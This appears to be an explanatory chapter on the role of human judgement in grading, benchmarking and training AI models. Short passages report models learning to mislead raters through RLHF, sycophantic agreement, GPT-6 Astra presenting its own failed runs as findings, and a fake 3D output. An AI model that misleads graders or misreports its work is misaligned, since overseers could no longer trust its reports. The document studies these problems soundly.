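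In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that some of the patterns networks use may be artefacts, and that an artefact can still be useful to people who understand how it arises. Such a pattern would be neither a real property of the body nor a plain mistake. In ultrasound, for example, a gallstone blocks the sound waves and leaves a dark streak behind it in the picture. Nothing in the body corresponds to the streak, but doctors use it to find gallstones because they know what produces it.

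The mark of a portable X-ray machine could be useful in the same way, because it suggests that staff thought the patient was too ill to move. But the doctor at the bedside already knows that, and the clue loses its value if the hospital changes its routine. People need to know what such a pattern is before they can decide whether to keep it, and that decision depends on what the model is for.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

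Unfamiliar ideas are easier to test in board games, because better moves win more games. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without copying human games, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked in AlphaZero for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to people.

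They treated each concept as a direction $v$ in the space of AlphaZero's internal representations, and searched for the direction whose entries had the smallest sum of absolute values, $\|v\|_1$, while meeting constraints that linked it to the concept. Keeping this sum small sets most of the entries to zero, which removes irrelevant information. Many of the concepts concerned plans, so the constraints could cover a sequence of positions.

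The team then discarded most of the candidates. A concept had to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and help another program that hadn't learned it choose better moves. The researchers then picked positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. In one position, most players would capture a pawn or piece with the rook on the side of the board where the fight was. AlphaZero instead withdrew its queen to regroup on the other side, the only plan that kept its advantage.

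Four of the world's top grandmasters tried to solve such positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often the second time. The study had only four players, some of the gain may have come from practice, and solving puzzles isn't the same as winning games. Still, the result suggests that people can learn at least some of the unfamiliar ideas behind AlphaZero's moves. Schut and colleagues suspect that players miss these moves because, unlike AlphaZero, they have formed habits about which principles usually apply in a position.

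### Go programs that lose to odd play

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, also learned by playing itself and is far better than any person. Yet researchers trained an opponent that beat a 2022 version in 97% of games. The opponent plays badly by ordinary standards, but it leads KataGo to misjudge a group of stones that forms a ring. People can learn this trick and beat the program with it, and can easily teach a beginner to defend against it.

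Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. KataGo's developers had already added examples of the trick to its training games. The researchers ran nine more rounds of training, in which an attacker looked for weaknesses in KataGo and KataGo trained against them. They also built a new program with a transformer in place of the usual convolutional network. They then trained new attackers against each repair, and the table shows how often these attackers won. KataGo plays better when it searches more before each move, and about 64 search steps per move are enough for superhuman play.

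| Version of KataGo | Search steps per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Trained on examples, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on more examples, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The retrained versions nearly always beat the attackers they had trained against. New attackers could still win, though it was harder when KataGo searched for longer. Most of their successful attacks were variations on the same ring that looked almost the same to a person but were different enough to defeat KataGo. Training the attacker that won 81% of games took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat. The transformer lost to the trick as well, so the convolutional design was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that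 self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only itself may never face the positions that would expose its mistake.

KataGo's mistake is clear because it loses the game, whereas people can dispute whether an adversarial image still shows its original class. Learning through self-play produced moves worth teaching to grandmasters, but it also left a weakness that an amateur can see. A difference from human judgement can therefore be an improvement or a defect, and one program can have both. A rating based on ordinary games would show KataGo's strength but not this weakness.

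## Human judgement as answer key, baseline and grader

The rules of Go determine who wins, so developers can tell whether KataGo played well without relying on human judgement. Most tasks don't have a built-in way to score the result, so developers rely on people to provide the correct answers, set the baseline and grade the model's output. How far we can trust these people depends on what makes an answer right.

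| What makes the answer right | Example | If a model and people disagree |
|---|---|---|
| People's judgement | What a user meant by a request | The model is wrong |
| A fact that people judge from evidence | Whether a patient has pneumonia | Either could be wrong |
| A fact that something else can check | Whether a proof is valid, when a program can check every step | The check decides |

Real tasks can mix these roles. If a user asks for a short summary, only that user knows how short it should be, so strangers' ratings are evidence of what the user wanted. A diagnosis may become checkable after a biopsy. When a program checks a proof, a person still has to judge whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

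### Wrong labels and disputed labels

*Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) dates the practice of ranking models by their scores on a shared set of labelled examples to the 1980s. The labels are the answer key, so a model that classifies a mislabelled picture correctly is marked wrong.

ImageNet's builders searched the web for each class name and asked online workers whether the resulting pictures contained that object. A worker could confirm that a photograph showed a desk without having to say whether the laptop on it was more prominent, but "laptop" is then an error under the answer key. Some classes are hard to separate even in principle, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

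Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used trained models to flag labels that looked wrong, then asked people to check them. Across the datasets checked, people confirmed about half of the flagged errors. On that basis, at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set, which most researchers use as the test set, are wrong. The true share could be higher, because a wrong label isn't flagged when the models make the same mistake.

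An error rate of 6% is enough to reverse a ranking. A model that is always right would score 94%. Suppose another model gets 99% of the correctly labelled pictures right but repeats half of the key's mistakes, perhaps because the training labels contain similar ones. It scores

$$0.94 \times 0.99 + 0.06 \times 0.5 \approx 96.1\%,$$

and beats the perfect model.

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new ImageNet labels and allowed a picture to have several correct labels. The best models of the time predicted the new labels better than the original labels did. Once a model does this, a higher score on the original labels may just mean that it has learned the quirks of the people and procedures that produced those labels.

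People also disagree about pictures whose labels are correct. In *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected about 50 judgements for each of the 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, records how people's answers were spread over the ten classes. Nearly everyone agreed on most pictures, but people split on some.

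Viewers can disagree about a picture because it is unclear or because more than one answer is right. If half the viewers of a blurry picture of one animal answer "cat" and half answer "dog", they can't both be right, and the split measures how little the picture shows. If viewers split between "desk" and "laptop", both answers may be right. An answer key with one label per picture hides both kinds of disagreement, and a model that is confident about the blurry animal gets full credit if its guess happens to match the label.

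### A physics test with mistakes in its key

Experts make mistakes in answer keys too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from researchers in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and specialists in neighbouring fields much longer. The problems require known techniques rather than new theories. For example, one involves redoing a published calculation about black holes in four dimensions instead of five.

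The correct answer to a problem like this doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but the answer key consisted of the experts' own solutions, which could be wrong. To make the comparison as mechanical as they could, the researchers put numbers into the problems so that each answer became a number, or a list of numbers, that was hard to guess. Formulas would have been harder to compare because physicists can write the same one in many equivalent ways, and using a language model to decide whether two match would have added a new source of error.

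The best of five systems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 problems when it could search the web and run its own programs. It first appeared to have failed several more, but when the researchers went back to the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Astra's answers matched the experts' corrected solutions in every case. With 50 problems, each uncorrected error would have lowered Astra's score by two percentage points.

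Chandra and colleagues also found two problems that did not specify a convention, and the answer key now accepts each convention that the systems used. Astra failed only one problem, which no other system solved either. The task was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and the intended solution depends on a loose reading of the terms in the question. The person who set the problem knew how the curve had been made, so part of the task was to work out what that person meant, and human judgement does determine the right answer to that part.

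The corrections show that a disagreement can expose a mistake in the key, but not that the rest of the key is correct. If Astra and an expert had made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to recheck the answer. Some experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems, so the key was not completely independent of the kind of system it was used to test.

Other physics tests seem to have similar trouble. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a 2026 study in which experts re-graded leading benchmarks, found broken evaluations and scores close to the maximum. As models improve, they make fewer real errors but the mistakes in the answer key remain, so those mistakes will account for a larger share of the models' apparent errors.

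### Where the human score on ImageNet came from

For years, researchers compared image classifiers with a human error rate of 5.1% on ImageNet. That figure, from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2015), is the error rate of one person, who practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500. For each picture, the annotator guessed five of the 1,000 classes and was marked correct if any of them matched the label. A second annotator, who had practised on only 100 pictures, labelled 258 and had an error rate of 12.0%.

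GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, got 6.8% of the first annotator's pictures wrong, so it did worse than that annotator and apparently much better than the second. In 2015, He, Zhang and colleagues reported an error rate of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* and announced in the subtitle that they had surpassed human-level performance. The first annotator's error rate of 5.1% was measured on 1,500 pictures, which gives it a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points either way. The difference of 0.16 points is therefore too small to show that the network was better than even that one annotator.

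Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) compared people and models more carefully in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. They trained five people on the classes and accepted more than one label for a picture when more than one was correct. Only the newest models matched the best of the five. The people were still more accurate than every model on the 590 classes that are objects rather than living things. The models made up the difference on animals and plants, where a person has to learn to tell apart more than a hundred breeds of dog.

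The five people did as well on a second set of test pictures as on the first, but every model did worse. Other researchers had collected the second set by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. A single human score on one test set would not have shown the models' drop, which matters more than that score to anyone who wants to use a model on new pictures.

Practice and patience explain much of the difference between 5.1% and 12.0%, and neither has much to do with human eyesight. The right baseline depends on what we want to find out. To judge whether a model could replace the people who now do a job, we should test those people under their normal working conditions. Their average score is of little use for judging whether the pictures contain enough information for the task, and even the best worker's score is only a lower limit on the accuracy the pictures allow.

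### Human error is not the lowest possible error

Some practitioners treat human error as an estimate of the best that any model could do. Clark and Clark (2019), in *Deriving a Quantitative Relationship Between Resolution and Human Classification Error*, write the assumption out for tasks of perception:

$$\text{human error} \approx \text{Bayes error} \approx \text{maximum trained model performance}$$

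Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach with the given inputs. If $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that an input $x$ has the correct label $y$, the best strategy is always to choose the most probable label, and its error rate is

$$1 - \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_y P(y \mid x)\Big].$$

Suppose nine out of ten pictures that look exactly like $x$ show a cat. The best answer is "cat", which is wrong one time in ten. Training cannot reduce the error rate below that without a better picture.

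Bayes error depends on what the input contains, while human error also depends on how much of that people can use. Eye doctors do no better than chance at telling a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, but Poplin and colleagues' network had an AUC of 0.97. Estimating Bayes error from the doctors' error rate would have wrongly implied that the photographs contain no information about sex.

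Clark and Clark restrict the assumption to good data and to things at which people are expert, such as recognising faces, cats and cars. For X-rays, they suggest using the average error of the top five specialists. These limits make the assumption more reasonable, and they accept that models can surpass people, though with more difficulty. But their experiment shows how the two error rates can differ. They shrank pictures of handwritten digits to sizes between 28 × 28 pixels and a single pixel, and asked people to name the digit or press a button if they couldn't recognise it, which counted as an error. A person who couldn't recognise any of the one-pixel pictures, and pressed the button every time, would have an error rate of 100%. A program that always answered "1" would be right about one time in ten, and it could do better by using the pixel's brightness, since a 1 takes less ink than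 an 8.

A model can also beat the human score without perceiving anything that people miss, if human judgement defines the right answer and people disagree. Suppose 70% of users read an ambiguous request one way and 30% read it another way. Two users chosen at random agree with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$. A model that always chooses the more common reading agrees with a random user 70% of the time, which is twelve points more often than two users agree with each other. It is still wrong for every user in the minority.

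### Exams written for people

Developers often test language models with exams written for people. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) asks what justifies drawing conclusions about a model's understanding from its score.

An exam covers only a tiny share of the possible questions about a subject. It still works for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and one or two good questions will expose the mistake. If a model can misunderstand haikus in ways that no person would, it might pass those questions and still fail on others.

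Let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function $f$ that marks each of them as valid or invalid, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might have, and $\mathcal{F}_l$ is the set that language models might have. A set of questions $S$ is a keystone if it is a smallest set for which

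$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = f^*.$$

A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must therefore have understood the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers them correctly but its interpretation is still wrong somewhere. (The name comes from the fake villages that Potemkin is said to have built to impress visitors.)

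Two different understandings of a concept can produce the same exam answers, just as two decision boundaries can fit the same examples. An exam tests only a few of the cases a concept covers. When a person takes it, we infer how they would handle the other cases from what we know about people, and that inference may not hold for a model. A model's high score still predicts high scores on similar exams, but not necessarily good performance on the other tasks that are usually the reason for giving the exam.

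Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that a keystone test is valid for models if $\mathcal{F}_l = \mathcal{F}_h$, and that human exams are valid only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do. The second claim is too strong, because the test is valid as long as no misunderstanding a model might have would let it answer every question in $S$ correctly. A model's misunderstandings could be completely unlike a person's and still lead to wrong answers on the exam. But exam writers choose questions to catch human mistakes, so they catch other kinds only by luck.

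The researchers tested seven language models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. They first asked each model to define a concept. If the definition was correct, they asked the model to decide whether given examples fitted the concept, to produce new examples that met certain conditions, and to edit examples so that they did or didn't fit.

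The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often they then failed to use them. For classification, where guessing is right half the time, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate so that 1 means no better than guessing. The last column gives the error rate before doubling.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | 27.5% |
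| Producing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |

They also asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate conversation whether its text fitted the concept. The average inconsistency was 0.22, on a scale where 1 is again no better than guessing. GPT-4o scored 0.64, so it contradicted itself about a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04 but failed the three tasks about as often as the other models. Conflicting ideas of the same concept therefore can't explain its mistakes, though they might explain GPT-4o's.

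In a third, automated test, each model wrote new questions related to exam questions it had answered correctly, answered them, and graded its own answers. The models also wrote slightly wrong answers on purpose, so that a model that approved everything would not look consistent. The average potemkin rate was 0.62, which is double the raw rate of about 31%. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound, because the test misses cases where a model wrongly approves a bad answer.

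The main objection is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. Mancoridis and colleagues considered whether the tasks were too hard, but rejected this after looking at mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme. But such examples don't show how often people would fail the same tasks. Plenty of people can define a Shakespearean sonnet without being able to write one that scans, so a correct definition wouldn't be a keystone for them either.

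The formal definition is also very strict. A single wrong answer shows that $f \neq f^*$, so by this standard a person who understands a concept but slips once in a hundred questions has potemkin understanding. Firestone's distinction between performance and competence applies here too. In one analysis, Mancoridis and colleagues required correct answers to some classification questions as well as a correct definition, and found that this helped only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. Someone with 95% accuracy on each question would get all ten right only 60% of the time.

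The answer keys are also open to doubt when they depend on human judgement. In game theory, a program could check whether a model's example had the required properties. For the classification test in psychology, behavioural scientists decided which biases appeared in 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. A model that disagrees with the scientists about a stranger's state of mind has not necessarily misunderstood the concept.

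The models are also old, so their exact rates are weak evidence about current models. The argument about exams doesn't depend on those rates, and there is a newer case in physics. Physicists select students largely by testing how well they solve problems, in competitions, entrance tests and qualifying exams. A student who could solve 49 of the 50 problems in *TheoPhysEval* would be an extraordinary physicist. Chandra and colleagues nevertheless report from experience that current systems are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard, and that the problems they propose tend to focus on dull details. They say these are impressions, and other researchers may have different ones. But if they are right, an exam that works for choosing students leads to the wrong conclusion about a model.

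### Raters who reward confidence, agreement and style

People who grade a model's answers can prefer the wrong one. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. They sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistake over a correct answer.

Confidence has a similar effect. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) describes an experiment in which models wrote answers that varied in assertiveness. The tone changed how many factual errors raters thought they saw. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that training a model on human ratings makes it more assertive.

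Training that rewards whatever raters approve of can make errors harder for them to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by giving raters a few minutes to decide whether each answer to a question about a long text or a programming problem was correct. Training on human feedback made the answers more convincing but no more correct. Raters accepted wrong answers more often, by 24% for the texts and 18% for the programs.

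The researchers could measure this only because they had another way to check which answers were correct, such as running tests on a program. When a user asks for advice on a difficult decision, there is usually no such test, and a high rating from a rater who was merely persuaded looks the same as one from a rater who has good reasons.

On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers, longer answers and answers with more formatting tend to win. In *Does Style Matter?*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024) adjusted the rankings for length and formatting, and several models changed places. Whether the original votes were biased depends on what the visitor asked. A tidier packing list is better for a visitor who prefers it, but bullet points shouldn't count when the question is whether two drugs are safe to take together.

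### Judging research proposals

A carefully designed process can make people more reliable judges. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked whether models can recognise a good AI safety research proposal. They had a model write the proposals. Groups of four experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time, barely above chance. After the discussions, estimated agreement was 68%, counting only judgements that researchers described as strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

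Baig and colleagues measured agreement with the other two researchers in the group, who had held a separate discussion, so the result doesn't just reflect the more persuasive researcher winning each discussion. Some disagreements had ordinary causes, such as one person misreading the proposal, and talking is a good way to correct those. Others were about whether a technique would work.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, and nearly all the models' scores were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

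The human figure is also an estimate. Often no single researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues took the two scores from researchers chosen at random. This adds noise, because one researcher may mark more harshly than another. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

Claude Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it matched the researchers on only about four of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. So the model may have been applying a consistent standard that the researchers didn't share, rather than guessing.

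Disagreement with the researchers doesn't prove that the model's standard was worse. A good proposal is presumably one that would lead to useful results if someone carried it out. The researchers' preferences are evidence of this, but the test has to treat them as the answer because nobody has carried out the proposals. Selecting pairs on which researchers agree removes a lot of noise, but it can't remove a mistake that they all make, such as a shared enthusiasm for a method that later fails. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

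The choice of judges can matter as much as their number. *SoundnessBench* (2026) has two sets of labels for the same research proposals, one from reviews at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and the other from experts who saw only the proposal. The ICLR reviewers had also seen the project's results, which helped them judge whether the idea was sound, but that makes their labels an unfair standard for a model that has seen only the plan. Measured against the experts' labels, the model LLaMA-3.3-70B recognised every strong proposal but only 5.4% of the weak ones, so a test with only strong proposals would have made it look like an excellent judge. With a more aggressive prompt, it recognised 55.6% of the weak proposals and 74.4% of the strong ones.

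### What people find when they check the work

Despite these problems, people who examine a model's work carefully can find faults that automatic scores miss. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grades them against the standards it applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would still have rejected or sent back each piece of work if an employee had handed it in.

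In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models can do. A grader who checked only whether the report had a clear finding supported by data could miss this error, because finding it required checking what caused the failures.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead the index Epoch calculates from benchmark scores. Doing best on benchmarks was therefore not enough to make a model's work acceptable.

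Some of these failures, such as misreading a faulty experiment, would be mistakes at any employer, but others may reflect Epoch's taste. A clean, simple chart is better than a cluttered one partly because Epoch's designers and readers think so, and another employer might grade the same work differently. This isn't a flaw when grading house style, because Epoch's judgement determines the right answer.

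Automatic graders are cheaper, but they can miss such mistakes for the same reasons that models make them. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a fake 3D image by GPT-5.5. To catch it, a grader had to open the project file and inspect the shapes inside, and a model that can't reliably operate the software won't do that. On GDPval, an OpenAI test based on professional work, the automatic grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. Because that figure is an average over all the work, it doesn't show whether the grader missed minor differences in quality or the few outputs that were fake.

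## Training models to be more human-like

If a model resembles people and also performs well, its training data may explain both. To find out whether human-likeness itself helps, researchers have to make a model more human-like and see what else changes. Some methods do this indirectly. Training on images degraded to match an infant's sight raises shape bias, and adversarial training brings a network's decision boundary closer to people's. Training on human judgements is more direct.

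### How AligNet works

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in November 2025) describes AligNet, a method of this kind that starts from the odd-one-out choices in THINGS. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives an example of the problem AligNet addresses. Asked to pick the odd one out from a fox, a cat and a starfish, most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they give more weight to background colour and texture.

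The THINGS choices cover fewer than 2,000 pictures, and the models that the researchers trained directly on these choices overfitted. Nearly all of these models got worse at learning ImageNet classes from a single example. AligNet avoids this problem in three steps.

The first step produces a teacher. The researchers took SigLIP-So400m, a large model that had learned to match images with text, and froze its weights. On top they fitted a small adapter that turns each representation $x$ into $x' = Wx + b$, choosing $W$ and $b$ to minimise

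$$\text{mismatch with human choices} + \lambda\,\|W - cI\|^2,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $c$ is the average of the numbers on $W$'s diagonal. The second term keeps the adapter close to a plain rescaling, so pictures that were near neighbours mostly stay near each other. The human choices enter as probabilities, estimated from the whole dataset, so the teacher also learns which triplets people find ambiguous. Its agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a human–human ceiling of 66.7%.

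In the second step, the teacher labelled a much larger set of pictures. The researchers sorted the 1.28 million ImageNet training pictures into clusters and drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The teacher gave a probability to each possible choice, and no person looked at these triplets.

Finally, the researchers trained other models, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving their weights far from their starting values. Some of the students had originally learned from labels, some from captions and some from images alone.

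### What changed in the students

To test the students on new judgements, Muttenthaler and colleagues asked 473 people to pick the odd one out in three kinds of picture triplet. Coarse triplets had pictures from three different categories, fine triplets had three from one category, and boundary triplets had two from one category and one from another. The table gives agreement with people for one student, a transformer first trained on ImageNet labels. The middle column is a control in which the teacher had no adapter, so no human choices went into its labels.

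| Test | Before | Teacher without human choices | AligNet | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | 34.9% | 47.5% | 60.5% | 66.7% |
| Coarse | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0% | 57.0% | 60.0% | 65.9% |
| Boundary | 88.7% | 91.7% | 94.0% | 89.2% |

The student scores higher than people on two of the tests because of how they are scored. The last three figures for people measure how often one person agreed with the majority of the others who saw the same triplet, and a model can exceed that just by giving the most common answer.

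The students also became less certain on triplets that took people longer to answer. Before the training, this transformer placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours or textures, but afterwards it placed them near other animals.

AligNet also improved other abilities. The researchers gave four models a single labelled example of each class in ten image sets, and AligNet raised accuracy in 32 of the 40 cases. On BREEDS, a test of distribution shift in which a model might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognise poodles, every model improved on all four datasets. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that models tend to misclassify. Those photographs are unaltered, so the result is little evidence of how well the models would withstand deliberate attacks.

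AligNet training made some results worse. The SigLIP students lost a little accuracy on blurred or noisy pictures and on drawings and sculptures. DINOv1, which had learned from unlabelled images, became worse at predicting which of two distorted image patches people would find closer to an original. SigLIP2, a newer and stronger model, usually improved on the one-example tests but gained almost nothing or got worse on several altered versions of ImageNet. Models that start out strong may therefore have less to gain from AligNet.

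### How much of the gain came from people

The control in the table is important because AligNet's students also learn from a stronger model and train on triplets chosen to bring out differences between categories. For the transformer, a teacher without human choices produced 20 of the 32 points gained on coarse triplets. But the same control lowered the agreement of DINOv2, another student, from 57.4% to 49.4%, while the full method raised it to 68.6%, so the human choices do matter for agreement with people.

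The human choices matter much less for learning from one example, where Muttenthaler and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from the teacher and the training method. Adding the human choices improved results further in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset, a small but statistically significant gain. Choosing triplets at random worked much worse than using the teacher's clusters, but choosing them by ImageNet's own labels worked as well as the clusters did.

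For BREEDS, the researchers argue indirectly that the human choices play a larger part. Even the teacher model improved when they trained it on the AligNet triplets, and some students outperformed the teacher on one of the four datasets. They call this suggestive, which seems right, because the selection of triplets could also have produced these gains.

The human choices did change what the students treat as similar. Muttenthaler and colleagues found 200 pairs of pictures whose similarity differed most between AligNet and the control, and asked 49 people to rate how similar the content of each pair was. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with AligNet's similarities and at −0.12 with the control's. The instructions told people to ignore superficial visual features, so this supports a claim only about similarity of meaning.

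### Why very unhuman models can also learn quickly

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, argue that moderately human-like models should be the worst at learning from few examples, worse than the least human-like models.

Their argument treats teaching as sending messages over a noisy line. Alice sees a new object and wants to tell Bob where it belongs among objects they both know. She can only answer questions such as "is it closer to the cat than to the car?", and each answer carries one bit. Bob interprets the answers using his own representation, in which a proportion $\epsilon$ of such comparisons come out the other way. Information theory gives the useful information per answer as

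$$C = 1 + \epsilon \log_2 \epsilon + (1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon).$$

The number of answers Bob needs is proportional to $1/C$. If he and Alice disagree on 10% of comparisons, he needs about 1.9 times as many answers as he would with perfect agreement. At 40% he needs about 34 times as many, and at 50% he learns nothing from the answers. At 90% he again needs about 1.9 times as many, because he can reverse every answer and be right 90% of the time. A plot of learning performance against agreement is therefore U-shaped.

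Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 vision models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. They measured how well each model learned the classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures, from between one and 80 examples per class. Models whose representations were much more or much less aligned with people's than average tended to learn better, even after they adjusted for accuracy on ImageNet. They estimate that alignment can predict about 20% of the variation in learning from one example.

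Performance under distribution shift had a similar pattern. The table gives average accuracy for groups of five models, without the adjustment.

| Representational alignment | ImageNet-A | Drawings, toys and other renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 59.9% | 61.6% | 48.1% |
| Closest to average | 10.3% | 39.2% | 26.9% |
| Lowest | 30.9% | 51.3% | 38.1% |

The data match the theory less closely than they appear to. In the theory, the bottom of the U is at 50% agreement, but the researchers measured each model's distance from the average model, which need not be at 50%. The theory also depends on Bob knowing that his answers are reversed, and nobody has shown that the models at the bottom of the ranking are reversed versions of people. Models from the same family also cluster together. The BEiT models, a family of transformers, all had very low alignment and learned very well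 from few examples, so they may account for much of the left side of the U.

A model like BEiT can do well for a simpler reason. These tests fit a new final layer to the model's representation, and that layer works if the classes are easy to separate, even if pictures that people find similar don't lie close together. The networks that Braun and colleagues analysed show that the same information can be arranged in very different ways. Arranging pictures by human-like similarity works well for classes that people invented, but other arrangements can work too.

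Alignment was a weaker predictor for pictures less like those used to measure it, such as small grey pictures of clothes, and weaker still for handwritten digits. Sucholutsky and Griffiths expect human-like representations to be of little use for problems such as protein folding, where a model should match the physics.

### Learning which actions people approve of

Similarity could also matter for learning values. An assistant that is scolded for stealing sweets should learn to avoid similar acts without having to try each one. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested whether judging similarity as people do helps with this.

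The study used 50 short descriptions of actions, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride. People rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, honesty and fairness, and other people rated how similar the actions were to each other. A simple learning program then repeatedly chose one of ten available actions and received a score close to the average human rating. It had 1,000 turns to learn about 25 of the actions and was then tested on the other 25 without further learning. The program relied on fixed similarities between the actions, taken from one of 20 language models.

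On the new actions, programs with more human-like similarities usually did better. For morality, representational alignment correlated at 0.63 with the average score and at −0.69 with the number of bad choices, defined as actions rated below 50. The similarities between old and new actions mattered most, as one would expect, because the program uses them to apply what it has learned to the new actions. However, more human-like similarities didn't help with ratings of how difficult an action is.

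The evidence for safer behaviour during learning is weaker. More human-like programs made fewer bad choices for six of the ten qualities but slightly more for morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty. Wynn and colleagues explain that the extra bad choices were actions rated just below 50, and that these programs chose far fewer of the worst actions. If so, counting the actions rated below 50 is a poor way to measure harm, but the favourable results for the other six qualities come from the same count.

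Two further experiments changed the similarities directly. In the first, the researchers blended each language model's similarities with the human ones, and performance improved as the human share grew. In the second, they compared the human similarities with similarities based only on the length of each description. The table gives the results for morality.

| Similarities based on | Average score while learning | Bad choices while learning | Average score on new actions | Bad choices on new actions |
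|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 80.0 | 38 | 71.3 | 18 |
| Length of the description | 44.1 | 594 | 51.6 | 438 |

When the program's reward was the length of the description, the length-based similarities did better during learning than the human ones, so human similarities are useful for some goals and not for others. Doing better than length-based similarities on morality is an easy test, though, because nobody would expect length to predict morality. People may also have rated two actions as similar partly because both seemed wrong, in which case their ratings already contained some of the moral judgement the program had to learn.

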